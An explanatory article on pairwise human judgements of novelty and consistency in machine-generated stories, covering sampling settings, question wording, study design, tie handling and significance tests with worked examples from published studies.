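# Human pairwise judgements of novelty and consistency in machine-generated text, and how they compare with automatic metrics

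## Why ask people to choose between two texts?

Pairwise human evaluation compares programs that write text. An annotator, a person who judges texts for a study, reads two texts that two programs wrote from the same starting point and says which is better on a stated criterion, such as being more novel or contradicting itself less. Researchers repeat this over many texts, usually with several annotators, and count the answers. They use the method particularly for stories and other open-ended writing, because these have no answer key.

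### How a language model continues a text

A language model takes a passage and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the passage and runs the computation again on the longer passage. The starting text is called the prompt, and the text the program adds is called the continuation.

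A model's probabilities don't determine which token to pick, and the obvious rule, choosing the most probable text, works badly for stories. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) gave OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. When they searched for a highly probable continuation, the output got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. When they drew each token at random, in proportion to its probability, they got a paragraph about "Bolivian Cavalleros" that had almost nothing to do with the opening. They attributed this second failure to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together probable enough that a random draw sometimes picks one. The model must then continue from the mistake.

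Two settings give some control over this. Suppose a model has written "She tied the boat to the" and gives the next word these probabilities: "pier" 0.60, "dock" 0.25, "post" 0.10, "moon" 0.05. (A real vocabulary is much larger.) One setting, temperature, changes these probabilities. The program divides each token's raw score *u* by the temperature *t*, so the token's probability becomes exp(*u*/*t*) divided by the sum of exp(*u*/*t*) over all tokens. At *t* = 1 nothing changes. At *t* = 0.5 "pier" rises to 0.83 and "moon" falls below 0.01, while at *t* = 2 "pier" falls to 0.43 and "moon" rises to 0.12. As *t* approaches zero, the program writes "pier" every time.

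Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, cuts the list short. The program keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the rest and rescales what remains. With *p* = 0.9 the boat can go to the pier, the dock or the post, and never to the moon. The set shrinks where the model is nearly certain and grows where many words would do. (An older method, top-k, keeps the same number of candidates at every step.)

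Tying a boat to the moon might be the best line in a story or it might be nonsense, and the calculation is the same either way. One would therefore expect looser sampling settings to make stories more novel but somewhat less coherent. An early study, *Decoding Methods for Neural Narrative Generation* (2020), reports roughly this pattern, based on the researchers' own reading of their systems' output. It describes top-p stories as vivid and fun but prone to wander off topic, and some top-k stories as on topic for paragraphs but dull. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) found only a small effect with outside readers. Meta's Llama 2-Chat wrote stories at seven temperatures between roughly 0 and 2, and 36 people rated them on five-point scales. Rated novelty rose by about 0.3 of a point per unit of temperature, and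 difficulty in following the story rose by about 0.24.

Temperature and top-p matter even less on current models. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, varied both settings on three training stages of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Temperature made an appreciable difference only at the earliest stage, before the model was trained on preferences between answers. Top-p had no consistent effect at any stage. Several vendors have also removed these controls. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of code generation, Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward reject any non-default temperature or top-p, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon ignores them. A study of these commercial models therefore has to compare different models, prompts or levels of reasoning effort, rather than one model under two sampling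 methods, as a study from 2020 could. Here, "system" means a model together with its settings and its way of choosing words, which covers all of these cases.

### One prompt, two continuations

Take an invented prompt: "The ferry had stopped running in October, so Ruth rowed the mail across the lake herself." Two systems continue it.

Continuation A: "It took her forty minutes in calm weather. She tied up at the pier, carried the sack to the post office and was home before dark."

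Continuation B: "Most of the letters were addressed to the lake. She read those aloud over the side and waited, and on the evening ferry home she wrote down the replies."

Most readers would find nothing wrong with A, but they wouldn't remember it. B has an idea that most readers won't have met before, but it also has Ruth riding home on a ferry that stopped running in October. B should win on novelty and A on consistency. Studies name a criterion because annotators who are asked only which text is "better" have to decide for themselves how to weigh a good idea against a blunder, and two sensible people may decide differently.

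Suppose the story's human author had written, "By December she could walk it." This continuation is also good and shares almost no words with A or B, but that doesn't make either of them wrong. Translation is more constrained because the source text limits what the output may say. Holtzman and colleagues call such tasks directed generation, as opposed to open-ended generation, where many continuations are plausible. In *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?*, a survey of story evaluation, Yang and Jin (2024) conclude that measures for stories should follow the standards people apply, instead of relying only on comparison with one "correct" text. They note that BLEU and ROUGE, the traditional scores for overlap with a reference text, correlate poorly with human judgement.

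### Rating one text, or choosing between two

A study could instead show annotators each text by itself and ask for a mark out of five. This was the usual practice for a long time, but *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (Belz and Kow, 2010) describes several problems with it. People find it hard to decide whether a text deserves a 3 or a 4, they mean different things by a 4, and some avoid the ends of the scale. The marks are also only ordered categories, so averaging them assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as big as the step from 4 to 5, which nobody has shown.

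Annotators can differ widely in how they use a rating scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which concerns experts' aesthetic judgements and not texts, annotators' average marks on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of marks they gave at the extremes ranged from 10% to 81%. If the harshest marker happens to get more of one system's output, that system looks worse for reasons unrelated to its writing. Asking annotators to compare two texts removes much of this problem, because a harsh reader is harsh on both.

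Belz and Kow tested whether the advantage shows up in practice. They ran three pairs of experiments. Within each pair, both experiments used output from the same systems, but one collected ratings on scales and the other collected preferences. The first pair used introductions to Wikipedia articles about people, in which the systems had chosen how to refer to each person, such as by name or pronoun. The second used wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, and the third used short descriptions that pick out one piece of furniture or one face from a set of pictures. Annotators judged clarity and fluency, though the names of these criteria varied slightly. In the preference experiments, they saw two texts and moved a slider with no visible numbers towards the better one, moving it further if their preference was stronger.

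The table gives two of their measures, the number of system pairs that differed significantly and Kendall's W. W runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the annotators rank the systems more similarly.

| Texts | Criterion | Significant differences, ratings | Significant differences, preferences | Agreement (W), ratings | Agreement (W), preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia introductions | Clarity | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
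| Wikipedia introductions | Fluency | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Wind forecasts | Clarity | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Wind forecasts | Fluency | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Picture descriptions | Clarity | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Picture descriptions | Fluency | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

For clarity, preferences did better everywhere. For fluency, the results were mixed. Agreement barely changed, and on the Wikipedia texts every measure got slightly worse. Belz and Kow suspect this is partly because that experiment compared each system only with the original human-written article, not with other systems. They could measure self-consistency, meaning how well an annotator's repeated judgements match, only on the Wikipedia texts. It rose from 0.53 to 0.69 for clarity and stayed at about 0.71 for fluency.

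The numbers of significant differences should be compared with care, because the preference experiments on forecasts and pictures were also much bigger than their counterparts, and more data reveals more differences whatever the method. The forecast experiment had 1,210 trials, compared with 484 in its counterpart, and the picture experiment had 3,136, compared with 896. Only the two Wikipedia experiments were the same size, with 300 trials each. There, the preference experiment found seven more significant differences for clarity and three fewer for fluency.

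The picture descriptions provide better evidence. When annotators rated the clarity of single descriptions, the scores depended more on who the annotator was than on which system wrote the text (F-ratios of 13.1 and 6.4, where a higher ratio means a stronger effect). For preferences, the system's ratio was 46.5 and the annotator's was 1.3, which was not significant. Only the preferences depended mainly on the system, as a comparison of systems requires.

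Still, these were short factual texts, such as wind forecasts, generated by systems from 2010, and nobody was asked to judge their originality. The annotators also reported how strongly they preferred one text over the other, which a simple choice does not record.

A modern test in translation found a smaller benefit. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and simply choosing the better of two. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For English to German, alpha was 0.23 for single translations, 0.24 for the simple choice and 0.36 for side-by-side error marking. Seeing both texts therefore barely improved agreement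 when translators only chose the better one, but helped more when they also had to mark errors. The simple choice cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations, and the two methods gave the same winner for most pairs of systems.

### What a choice leaves out

A comparison ranks two texts but does not measure how good either one is, and the better of two poor texts is still poor. Continuation B would have won on consistency against three lines of gibberish, despite the ferry. A system can likewise beat every competitor in a study and still write bad stories.

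Researchers have partial remedies. One is to include a human-written text in the comparison, as Belz and Kow did with the Wikipedia originals, to give the other text a meaningful standard to beat. Another is to allow more answers. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), the language models that compared texts could answer "both good" or "both bad" as well as naming a winner, so many "both bad" answers would suggest that the texts were poor.

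The number of comparisons also grows quickly as systems are added. Ten systems make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, and each pair needs many texts. Peeperkorn and colleagues considered pairwise comparison for their temperature study but dropped it because their 31 stories would have made 465 pairs, with 36 participants to read them. Song and colleagues compared only five pairs of systems per language. Belz and Kow observed that people make relative judgements far more quickly than absolute ones, which offsets only some of the extra work.

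### Why researchers want a substitute

Thennal D K and Hatzel's study shows how expensive human judgements can be. Their annotators read a reference story and two others, and chose which of the two told the more similar story. Each judgement cost $1.30 and took an estimated four minutes. The researchers bought two judgements on each of 100 such sets. Their full comparison of ten models and human writers, which they automated, had 53,240 sets. One human judgement on each would have cost about $69,000 and taken about 3,500 hours, and adding a new model would have meant buying more.

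Thennal D K and Hatzel used three methods, one from each of the main types of substitute for human judges. A formula computes a score from the texts by a fixed rule. Theirs measured the similarity between numerical representations of each story's themes, actions and outcomes. A trained scorer is a model trained on many recorded choices to predict new ones. Those choices usually come from people, but Thennal D K and Hatzel used synthetic judgements. A judge model is a general-purpose language model, in their case GPT-5, that receives the texts and the criterion in a prompt and answers as an annotator would.

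Automatic metrics are repeatable, as well as cheap and fast. A formula returns the same number whenever it is given the same text and settings, whereas Belz and Kow's annotators did not always agree even with their own earlier judgements. Judge models are less repeatable than formulas because they produce their verdicts by sampling tokens, and some commercial services no longer accept a temperature setting, so researchers cannot turn the randomness down to zero. For experiments on code, *Beyond Passing Tests* recommends running the model several times and reporting how much the answers vary. The same recommendation applies to judging stories.

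## What are annotators asked, and how is a comparison run?

Researchers rarely use the word "novel" when they ask annotators to compare the novelty of two continuations. They ask which one is more "interesting or creative", or which one avoids clichés, so the answers also reflect qualities other than novelty. Questions about consistency have the same problem. A result such as "System X won on creativity" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the annotators were asked and shown.

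### Novelty, relevance and consistency

Recall the two continuations about Ruth and her boat. Perceived novelty is how unusual, surprising or original a reader finds a text. The letters addressed to the lake do well here, although a reader who had met the idea before would be less impressed. (Corpus novelty is different. It is how little of a text's wording or content occurs in a given body of earlier text, and a program can compute it without any reader.)

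Relevance is how well a continuation fits its prompt. Both continuations are relevant because they are about Ruth and the mail, while a paragraph on the history of postage stamps would not be. Consistency is the absence of contradiction, both within the text and between the text and its prompt. Continuation B is inconsistent because of its evening ferry. Coherence is broader and describes how well the parts of a text connect. Three sentences about Ruth's boots, her mother and the price of stamps might be consistent but still make an incoherent paragraph.

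In *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems*, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar (2021) surveyed the human evaluations in papers on creative text generation from two 2020 conferences. The most common criteria were meaning, syntactic correctness, novelty, relevance and emotional value, and the usual method was a rating scale, typically with five points. They advised researchers to make their questions as concrete as possible. "Meaning", the listed criterion closest to consistency, is not very concrete.

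Three later studies, all using pairwise comparisons, show how the questions have varied. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) collected comparisons of web text to test an automatic metric of the same name. *Agents' Room* (Huot, Amplayo and colleagues, 2024) compared methods of writing whole stories with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, including some that split the planning and writing among specialised copies of the model. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) tested whether small Qwen 2.5 models would write a better next chapter of a recent novel if they were trained to plan it first.

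| Criterion | Pillutla and colleagues | Huot and colleagues | Gurung and Lapata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Which is "more interesting or creative, given the context"? | Creativity: engaging characters, themes and imagery; no unintended clichés; original elements that the prompt did not mention | Creativity: engaging characters, themes and imagery; no overly clichéd characters or storylines |
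| Relevance | Part of which "makes more sense, given the context"? | Excluded: annotators were to judge the writing, not how well it followed the prompt | No separate question |
| Consistency | Part of the same question about sense | Part of "plot", along with structure and forward movement | Divided between "plot" (events follow logically) and "characters" (believable and conceptually consistent) |
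| Other questions | Which is more likely to be by a human? | Development, language use, overall preference | Development, language use, overall preference |

None of these studies asked about novelty alone. Questions about interest or engagement don't isolate it, because a familiar story can be interesting if it is told well, and stock characters can be engaging. Huot and colleagues came closest with "original elements", but they defined these as things the prompt did not explicitly mention, a standard so low that even the post office in continuation A would meet it.

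Consistency is even harder to recover from the answers. Under Pillutla and colleagues' wording, an annotator could reject the paragraph about postage stamps as irrelevant and continuation B for contradicting its prompt, and both would count as making less sense. Under Huot and colleagues' "plot", a story with a satisfying shape and one contradiction might beat a consistent story that goes nowhere. Their rubric also allowed surprising elements that seemed intentional, so a generous reader could take B's evening ferry as a deliberate surprise and rate the story higher for it.

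The studies also show that researchers' concerns have changed. In 2020, syntactic correctness was among the most common criteria. When Huot and colleagues asked annotators about language in 2024, they asked about variety, richness and literary devices, and did not mention grammar.

### Why researchers ask several questions

An overall preference doesn't show how annotators weighed different qualities. Gurung and Lapata compared their trained planner with the same model writing without a plan. Annotators preferred the planner's chapters 76% of the time overall, 81% for creativity and 80% for language, but only 53% for plot and 47% for characters. The separate answers suggest that planning made the chapters livelier but left the plots and characters about as good as before. That is surprising for a planning method, though the comparison had only 20 items with one judgement on each, so a few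 different answers would change the result.

Annotators may not judge each quality separately, even when each has its own question. A reader who is delighted by the letters to the lake may never notice the ferry, and may then report that B also makes more sense. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences answers about particular qualities. Pillutla and colleagues tried to prevent it by telling annotators that the questions could have different answers, and that some creative text doesn't fit its prompt. Huot and colleagues gave a similar warning and listed the overall preference after the four specific criteria. That order seems sensible, because asking for a favourite first would encourage people to defend it in their later answers.

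The warning may not have worked in the *MAUVE* study. Pillutla and colleagues used the answers to each of the three questions to rank nine sources of text, and the three rankings were nearly the same, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would mean identical orders). There were some differences. For example, the smallest GPT-2 model with top-p sampling came fifth for interest and seventh on both other questions.

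A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in ability. If larger models write text that is both more interesting and more sensible, honest answers to the two questions will agree. Because each annotator answered all three questions about a pair, the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Giving each question to different annotators could do so, but it would mean paying for the same text to be read several times. A cheaper test would be to insert a single contradiction into a lively continuation and see whether its score for interest falls too.

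### Choosing the prompts and producing the texts

A comparison begins with a set of prompts, which limit what the annotators can find. Pillutla and colleagues used the first 35 tokens of web pages. Many pages opened with menus or error messages, such as advice to disable an ad blocker, so the researchers checked 5,000 prompts by hand and kept the 1,831 that were well-formed English sentences.

Huot and colleagues used 55 prompts by writers who had taken part in workshops for the study. The prompts averaged 113 tokens, and some were very specific. One was for a non-scary story of about 2,500 words in which a ghost gives business advice to a food truck owner. The writer of that prompt supplied the story's strangest idea, so the systems could differ only in how they used it.

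Gurung and Lapata took five chapters from each of four novels published in 2024, hoping that the models had not seen the books in training. Instead of reading the novels, annotators received an outline of the whole story, a summary of the chapters so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a synopsis of the next one, which together averaged about 6,000 tokens. Shortening the reading was reasonable, but it weakens the test of consistency. If a new chapter contradicted something in chapter 3, an annotator could notice only if the summary or the notes included that detail.

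Every system then continues the same prompts. Pillutla and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, each with plain random sampling and with top-p sampling, along with the original human text. These nine sources form 36 pairs, and with 90 prompts per pair there are 3,240 comparisons.

Huot and colleagues also had nine sources: eight versions of their systems and the human writers. They report 9,900 pairwise ratings. Nine sources form 36 pairs, which across 55 prompts gives 1,980 pairs of stories, and five questions about each pair gives exactly 9,900. The total therefore appears to count answers to individual questions, with about a fifth as many story comparisons.

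### Keeping length under control

A longer continuation has more room for both good ideas and mistakes, so researchers usually try to keep lengths similar. Pillutla and colleagues used only continuations of at least 200 tokens and cut them all at 256. Many therefore stopped mid-thought, and the researchers told annotators not to worry about this. The cut makes the comparison fair, but annotators never judged an ending or saw contradictions that would have appeared later in the text.

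Gurung and Lapata let each generated chapter run from half to one and a half times the length of the real one. They also used a program to cut chapters off where the text became repetitive. Almost all the cuts were to chapters from one system, a model they had trained directly on the text of novels. Annotators therefore saw less repetition than that model had produced, but they still strongly preferred the other systems.

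Huot and colleagues left length mostly to the systems. Stories that Gemini wrote in one go averaged about 1,200 words, human stories about 1,440, and stories that systems wrote section by section more than 3,000. To check whether annotators simply liked longer stories, the researchers counted how often the longer of two stories won. Excluding ties, it won 51% of the time.

This figure is less reassuring than it looks, because opposite trends in length can cancel out in an average over all pairs. Human stories tended to beat the longer stories from the section-by-section systems, which in turn tended to beat the shorter stories from the one-go baselines. The check supports Huot and colleagues' claim that people did not prefer the human stories merely for their length, as intended. It doesn't show that length played no part when the section-by-section systems beat the baselines.

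*Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) used a more drastic remedy in its suspense experiments, replacing the segments of each story with summaries by a language model to remove the effects of wording and length. This leaves the sequence of events, which may be enough for judging suspense but would be a poor basis for judging style.

### Presenting the pair

Annotators should not know which system wrote which text. Researchers usually label the two texts A and B and remove obvious clues. Gurung and Lapata, for example, deleted anything that followed a model's own end-of-chapter marker. But a system's style can also identify it. One of Huot and colleagues' annotators commented that most of the stories seemed to draw on the same list of favourite words and phrases, which made them predictable. An annotator who notices this can probably pick out the human story without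 a label.

The comment also points to a difficulty specific to judging novelty. An image that seems fresh in the first story seems stale by the twentieth, so an annotator's verdict depends partly on what they have already read in the study. Huot and colleagues reduced this problem with a Latin square, which distributed items so that no participant judged the same prompt twice. Otherwise, someone might have read four stories about the ghost and the food truck, and the fourth would probably not have seemed original.

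They also randomised which story came first. Some people favour the first text they read, or click the left-hand button when they can't decide. If one system always appeared on the left, it would get all of those votes. Randomising the order splits them about equally between the systems, so they add noise without favouring either one.

### The choice of answers

The simplest design makes annotators choose between two texts, A and B. When the texts are equally good, annotators have to guess, and the data record a preference they don't have. Allowing ties solves this problem but lets annotators avoid hard decisions. Huot and colleagues allowed ties, offering three answers: A is better, B is better, or they are about the same.

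Pillutla and colleagues offered five answers: definitely A, slightly A, a tie, slightly B and definitely B. They asked annotators to use the tie "extremely sparingly", for no more than one pair in ten on any question. The limit pushes people to look harder for a difference, but it is only reasonable if at least nine pairs in ten have one. That is doubtful when the two texts come from the same model with slightly different sampling. The researchers merged the "slightly" and "definitely" answers for each text before the analysis, so the distinction did not affect the rankings.

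### Finding annotators and screening their work

The three studies differed most in their choice of annotators. Pillutla and colleagues recruited 214 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and opened the work to anyone because they thought it required only elementary reading skills. Eleven of the 214 made at least 50 judgements each. Huot and colleagues used writers and people with degrees in subjects such as literature, and limited them to five samples per sitting because the work was tiring. Gurung and Lapata used a similar marketplace, Prolific, but accepted only native English speakers who worked in creative writing.

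Annotators who are paid per judgement have a reason to hurry, so researchers check for carelessness. Pillutla and colleagues gave annotators instructions and two worked examples, told them to expect each judgement to take about 90 seconds, and paid $0.40 per judgement. The researchers discarded every judgement that took less than 25 seconds.

That filter catches annotators who click at random, but it will miss those who skim. Two continuations came to roughly 290 to 375 words, based on the researchers' conversion of tokens to words. Reading that much at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute takes 73 to 94 seconds, but the mean time for a whole judgement was 47 seconds. Many annotators must have been skimming, which probably matters more for consistency than for interest. An annotator can sense at a glance that a paragraph is lively, but has to remember the prompt while reading the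 last sentence to notice that Ruth is on the wrong boat.

Gurung and Lapata's annotators took about 30 minutes for each comparison, and the researchers also used the time spent to decide which annotators' work to keep. Such careful reading limited the size of the study. Each pair of systems was compared on 20 items, with one judgement per item, against 90 in the *MAUVE* study.

### Leaving the human author out

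A researcher must also decide whether to include the original human text in the comparisons. Gurung and Lapata first included the original chapters, but annotators preferred them almost every time, so the main study compared only the systems' outputs.

A comparison with a predictable result takes half an hour of a writer's time and provides almost no information about which system is better. If the human chapter beats both the planner and the baseline 20 times out of 20, the two systems look the same. But without the human chapter, the researchers lost a fixed point of comparison. The published preferences show that the planner beat its rivals, but only the brief remark about the preliminary tests indicates how far all the systems were from a published novelist.

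Pillutla and colleagues kept the human text in their comparisons and asked which text was more likely to be written by a human. They estimated that the best GPT-2 system, from 2019, would lose to the human text only 58% of the time. Taken at face value, the results oddly place a 2019 model close to human writers and a 2024 model far behind them.

The results probably differ because the tests did. In one, crowd workers read short extracts from ordinary web pages in under a minute, while in the other, professional writers studied whole chapters of published novels for half an hour. A model can sound human for 200 words without being able to construct a chapter. The questions also differed, since readers in one test guessed who wrote a text and those in the other judged which text was better. Gurung and Lapata also used small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, so their preliminary result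 doesn't measure the best systems of its time or those that have appeared since.

### Asking which text works most like the human one

*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a longer paper on the same metric, explains why Pillutla and colleagues asked about human authorship. Open-ended text should be coherent, fluent, creative and engaging, but these qualities are hard to define mathematically, so the researchers adopted a substitute goal, that the text should be able to pass for human writing.

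Li and colleagues also took human writing as the standard, but they asked about its effect on the reader instead of who wrote it. They studied how suspense and humour rise and fall over a story. A small model predicts how suspenseful or funny the next segment should be, and a larger one, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, writes a segment to match. Comedy shows most clearly why the method aims for a particular level and not simply for more suspense or humour. Without a target, the larger model tended to put a punchline in nearly every segment, whereas human comedians spend time on the setup.

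Their annotators read the opening of a story and its human author's continuation, followed by two generated continuations in random order, one from the new method and one from a rival method. They chose the generated continuation whose effect was closest to that of the human one and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For suspense they considered the story up to that point, and for humour only the segment itself. Five people judged each of 240 pairs, for a total of 1,200 judgements.

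If annotators had chosen the more suspenseful continuation, a system could have won by adding a threat to every paragraph. With this wording, it would lose by adding one where the human author had let the tension drop. It would also lose by writing something funnier than the human author did, so the method can show that a system matches the author but not that it surpasses them.

The design also treats the human author's text as a correct answer, which open-ended writing is supposed to lack, though it requires a looser match than word overlap does. Suppose the annotators had to compare the continuations about Ruth with the human author's line about the frozen lake, "By December she could walk it." B's strangeness would help it only if that line had unsettled the reader to a similar degree. The annotators would not judge which continuation is more original.

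Li and colleagues used these judgements to check an automatic score, so that they could then use that score to compare their methods. A language model produces the score by rating the suspense or humour of a segment from 0 to 100. They did not rank the methods directly from the human judgements because, they write, annotators disagree so much that this would have needed a prohibitive number of judgements.

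In each chosen pair, the scores of the two generated continuations differed by at least 20 points, and at least one was within 10 points of the human text's score. The majority of annotators agreed with the score on 94 of 114 suspense pairs (82%) and 91 of 126 humour pairs (72%). Annotators split three to two on 32 of the suspense pairs and 43 of the humour pairs. Excluding those pairs, agreement rose to 91% for suspense and 78% for humour.

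These percentages measure how often people agreed with the automatic score on pairs where it had found a large difference. They aren't win rates for the new method, and they don't cover pairs with smaller differences, which the researchers excluded. In a separate test, in which people rated stories segment by segment, Li and colleagues found that score gaps of less than 10 points gave little indication of which segment readers would find more suspenseful or funnier.

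## How do the answers become a win/lose table, and what can be read from it?

After a study, researchers have one answer from each annotator for every item and criterion. They reduce the answers on each item to one verdict and then count the verdicts. The rules they use for this can change a win rate by 15 percentage points, even when the answers are the same.

### From votes to verdicts

Suppose three annotators compare systems X and Y for novelty and may call a tie. These are invented votes on five items:

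| Item | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | X | X wins |
| 2 | X | X | Y | X wins |
| 3 | X | Tie | Y | None |
| 4 | Tie | Tie | X | Tie |
| 5 | Y | Y | Tie | Y wins |

Majority voting gives no verdict on item 3, where the three annotators each chose a different answer. The researcher can call the item a tie, drop it or pay a fourth annotator. Calling it a tie gives X 40% wins, 20% losses and 40% ties, while dropping it gives 50%, 25% and 25%. Such splits needn't be rare, since annotators answering at random would split this way on about 22% of items (6 in 27). Calling them ties is reasonable, but it groups items on which the annotators completely disagreed with items on which they agreed that the texts were equal.

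Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, averaged the votes on each item instead of taking the majority. They had up to ten annotators per experiment, who agreed with one another about 70% of the time. They declared a tie if the result was close enough, with a threshold of 0.2 for two models from the same family and 0.1 for models from different families. Averaging keeps information that a majority vote discards, but the number of ties then depends on the threshold.

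### Reading a published table

An early table of this kind appears in Guan, Huang and colleagues (2020), *A Knowledge-Enhanced Pretraining Model for Commonsense Story Generation*. They trained GPT-2 further on statements of everyday knowledge, such as what a telephone is for, and then on five-sentence stories. During the story training, the model also learned to distinguish real stories from ones automatically altered by shuffling, replacing or repeating sentences. They call this addition multi-task learning. Given the first sentence of a story, the model wrote the other four.

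They compared their model with eight alternatives on 200 openings. Five were rival systems, and three were versions of the model with one component removed. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair of stories on two criteria, and the majority judgement counted. "Grammaticality" meant that a story was natural and fluent. "Logicality" meant that it fitted its opening and that its events made causal and chronological sense, so it covered relevance and consistency. They did not ask the workers about novelty.

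These are the published percentages for grammaticality. The last column, *z*, is calculated from them and explained below.

| Guan and colleagues' model against | Win | Lose | Tie | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion (an earlier story generator) | 50.0 | 27.0 | 23.0 | 3.7 |
| DSRL (plans actions before writing) | 58.0 | 24.0 | 18.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-2, trained only on the stories | 54.0 | 24.5 | 21.5 | 4.7 |
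| GPT-2, not trained on the stories | 52.0 | 31.5 | 16.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-2, trained further on the stories | 42.0 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 2.4 |
| Own model without GPT-2's original training | 51.0 | 31.0 | 18.0 | 3.1 |
| Own model without the knowledge | 46.0 | 23.0 | 21.0 | 3.9 |
| Own model without multi-task learning | 37.5 | 31.0 | 31.5 | 1.1 |

With 200 items, the first row means 100 wins, 54 losses and 46 ties. (The table also has a kappa for each row, a measure of agreement that the next section explains.)

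Could two equally good systems have produced a gap of 100 to 54 by luck? Guan and colleagues used the sign test, which leaves out the ties and treats each remaining item as a coin toss. If the systems are equally good, each should win about half of the 154 decided items. For *W* wins and *L* losses, a good approximation is

*z* = (*W* − *L*) / √(*W* + *L*) = (100 − 54) / √154 ≈ 3.7

The *z* value measures how far the result lies from an even split, in units of the variation that chance alone would produce. A fair coin gives a *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction, the usual threshold for significance, about 5% of the time, and one beyond 3.7 about twice in 10,000 tries. The model won 65% of the decided items, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 72%. Its advantage over Fusion is therefore very unlikely to be luck, though the size of that advantage is uncertain.

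In the last row, however, the full model had 75 wins and 62 losses against the version without multi-task learning, or 55% of the decided items. This gives a *z* of 1.1, and equally good systems would produce a gap at least that large about 27% of the time. Guan and colleagues conclude that multi-task learning does not affect fluency, but the confidence interval runs from 46% to 63%, so the extra training might have made the stories slightly less fluent or considerably more fluent.

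### Checking the arithmetic

The grammaticality row for the model without the knowledge adds up to 90%, while every other grammaticality row adds up to 100%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because each of the 200 items counts for exactly half a percentage point and the table has one decimal place. A rule that drops three-way splits could explain it only if the rule applied to this row alone.

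A misprint is more likely, and its effect depends on which number is wrong. If ties should be 31%, the result doesn't change, because the wins and losses stay the same. If losses should be 33%, there are 92 wins and 66 losses, with a *p*-value (the probability of a gap this large by chance) of about 0.04. But the row has two asterisks, which mean a *p*-value below 0.01. If Guan and colleagues calculated the asterisks from the original votes, the loss figure is probably right and the error is in the wins or ties.

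When a table has such a row, it helps to check another version of the paper, counts elsewhere in the text and, if possible, the votes themselves. In their error analysis, Guan and colleagues write that 114 of 200 Fusion stories lost to their model on logicality, as did 102 of 200 from the GPT-2 trained further on the stories. These counts match the 57% and 51% in their table, which confirms that the percentages are shares of 200 items. They don't resolve the problem in the grammaticality row, though, and one logicality row, against DSRL, adds up to only 99%.

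The asterisks also need checking. The comparison with the GPT-2 trained further on the stories has two for grammaticality, but 84 wins to 56 gives a *p*-value of about 0.02 in a two-sided test and about 0.01 in a one-sided test, which counts only luck in the new model's favour. Guan and colleagues don't say which test they used. A one-sided test is legitimate if researchers choose it before seeing the results, but it makes an advantage in the expected direction easier to call significant.

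### What to do with the ties

A "win rate" can mean at least three things. Researchers can drop the ties, count each as half a win, or count them as losses by reporting wins as a share of all items. The following grammaticality results show how much this matters:

| Guan and colleagues' model against | Wins, losses, ties | Ties dropped | Ties split | Ties as losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 100, 54, 46 | 64.9% | 61.5% | 50.0% |
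| GPT-2, not trained on the stories | 104, 63, 33 | 62.3% | 60.3% | 52.0% |
| GPT-2, trained further on the stories | 84, 56, 60 | 60.0% | 57.0% | 42.0% |
| Own model without multi-task learning | 75, 62, 63 | 54.7% | 53.3% | 37.5% |

The treatment of ties can change the order of the win rates as well as their size. The model did better against Fusion than against the GPT-2 that had not trained on the stories when ties were dropped, but worse when ties counted as losses. Counting ties as losses also means that 50% is no longer the break-even point. For example, the 37.5% in the last row looks like a defeat, although the model won more often than it lost.

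Dropping ties can make a tiny difference look large. A system with six wins, four losses and 190 ties has a 60% win rate when ties are dropped, but most people reading its output would never notice that it was better. Counting each tie as half a win gives 50.5%, which describes their experience more accurately. A paper that reports all three counts lets its readers calculate whichever rate they need.

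Discarding unreliable answers has the same effect. In *PREFINE*, Ueda and Takayanagi (2025) tested a method that revises stories to suit a particular reader. A judge model compared each pair of stories twice, with the order reversed the second time, and they kept only the pairs where it chose the same story both times. On average, this removed 499 of 955 pairs. Their method's 83% win rate against Self-Refine, which revises stories to fixed general standards, therefore applies to perhaps half of the items. If that comparison lost the average number of pairs and each discarded pair counted as a tie, worth half a win, the rate would be about 66%.

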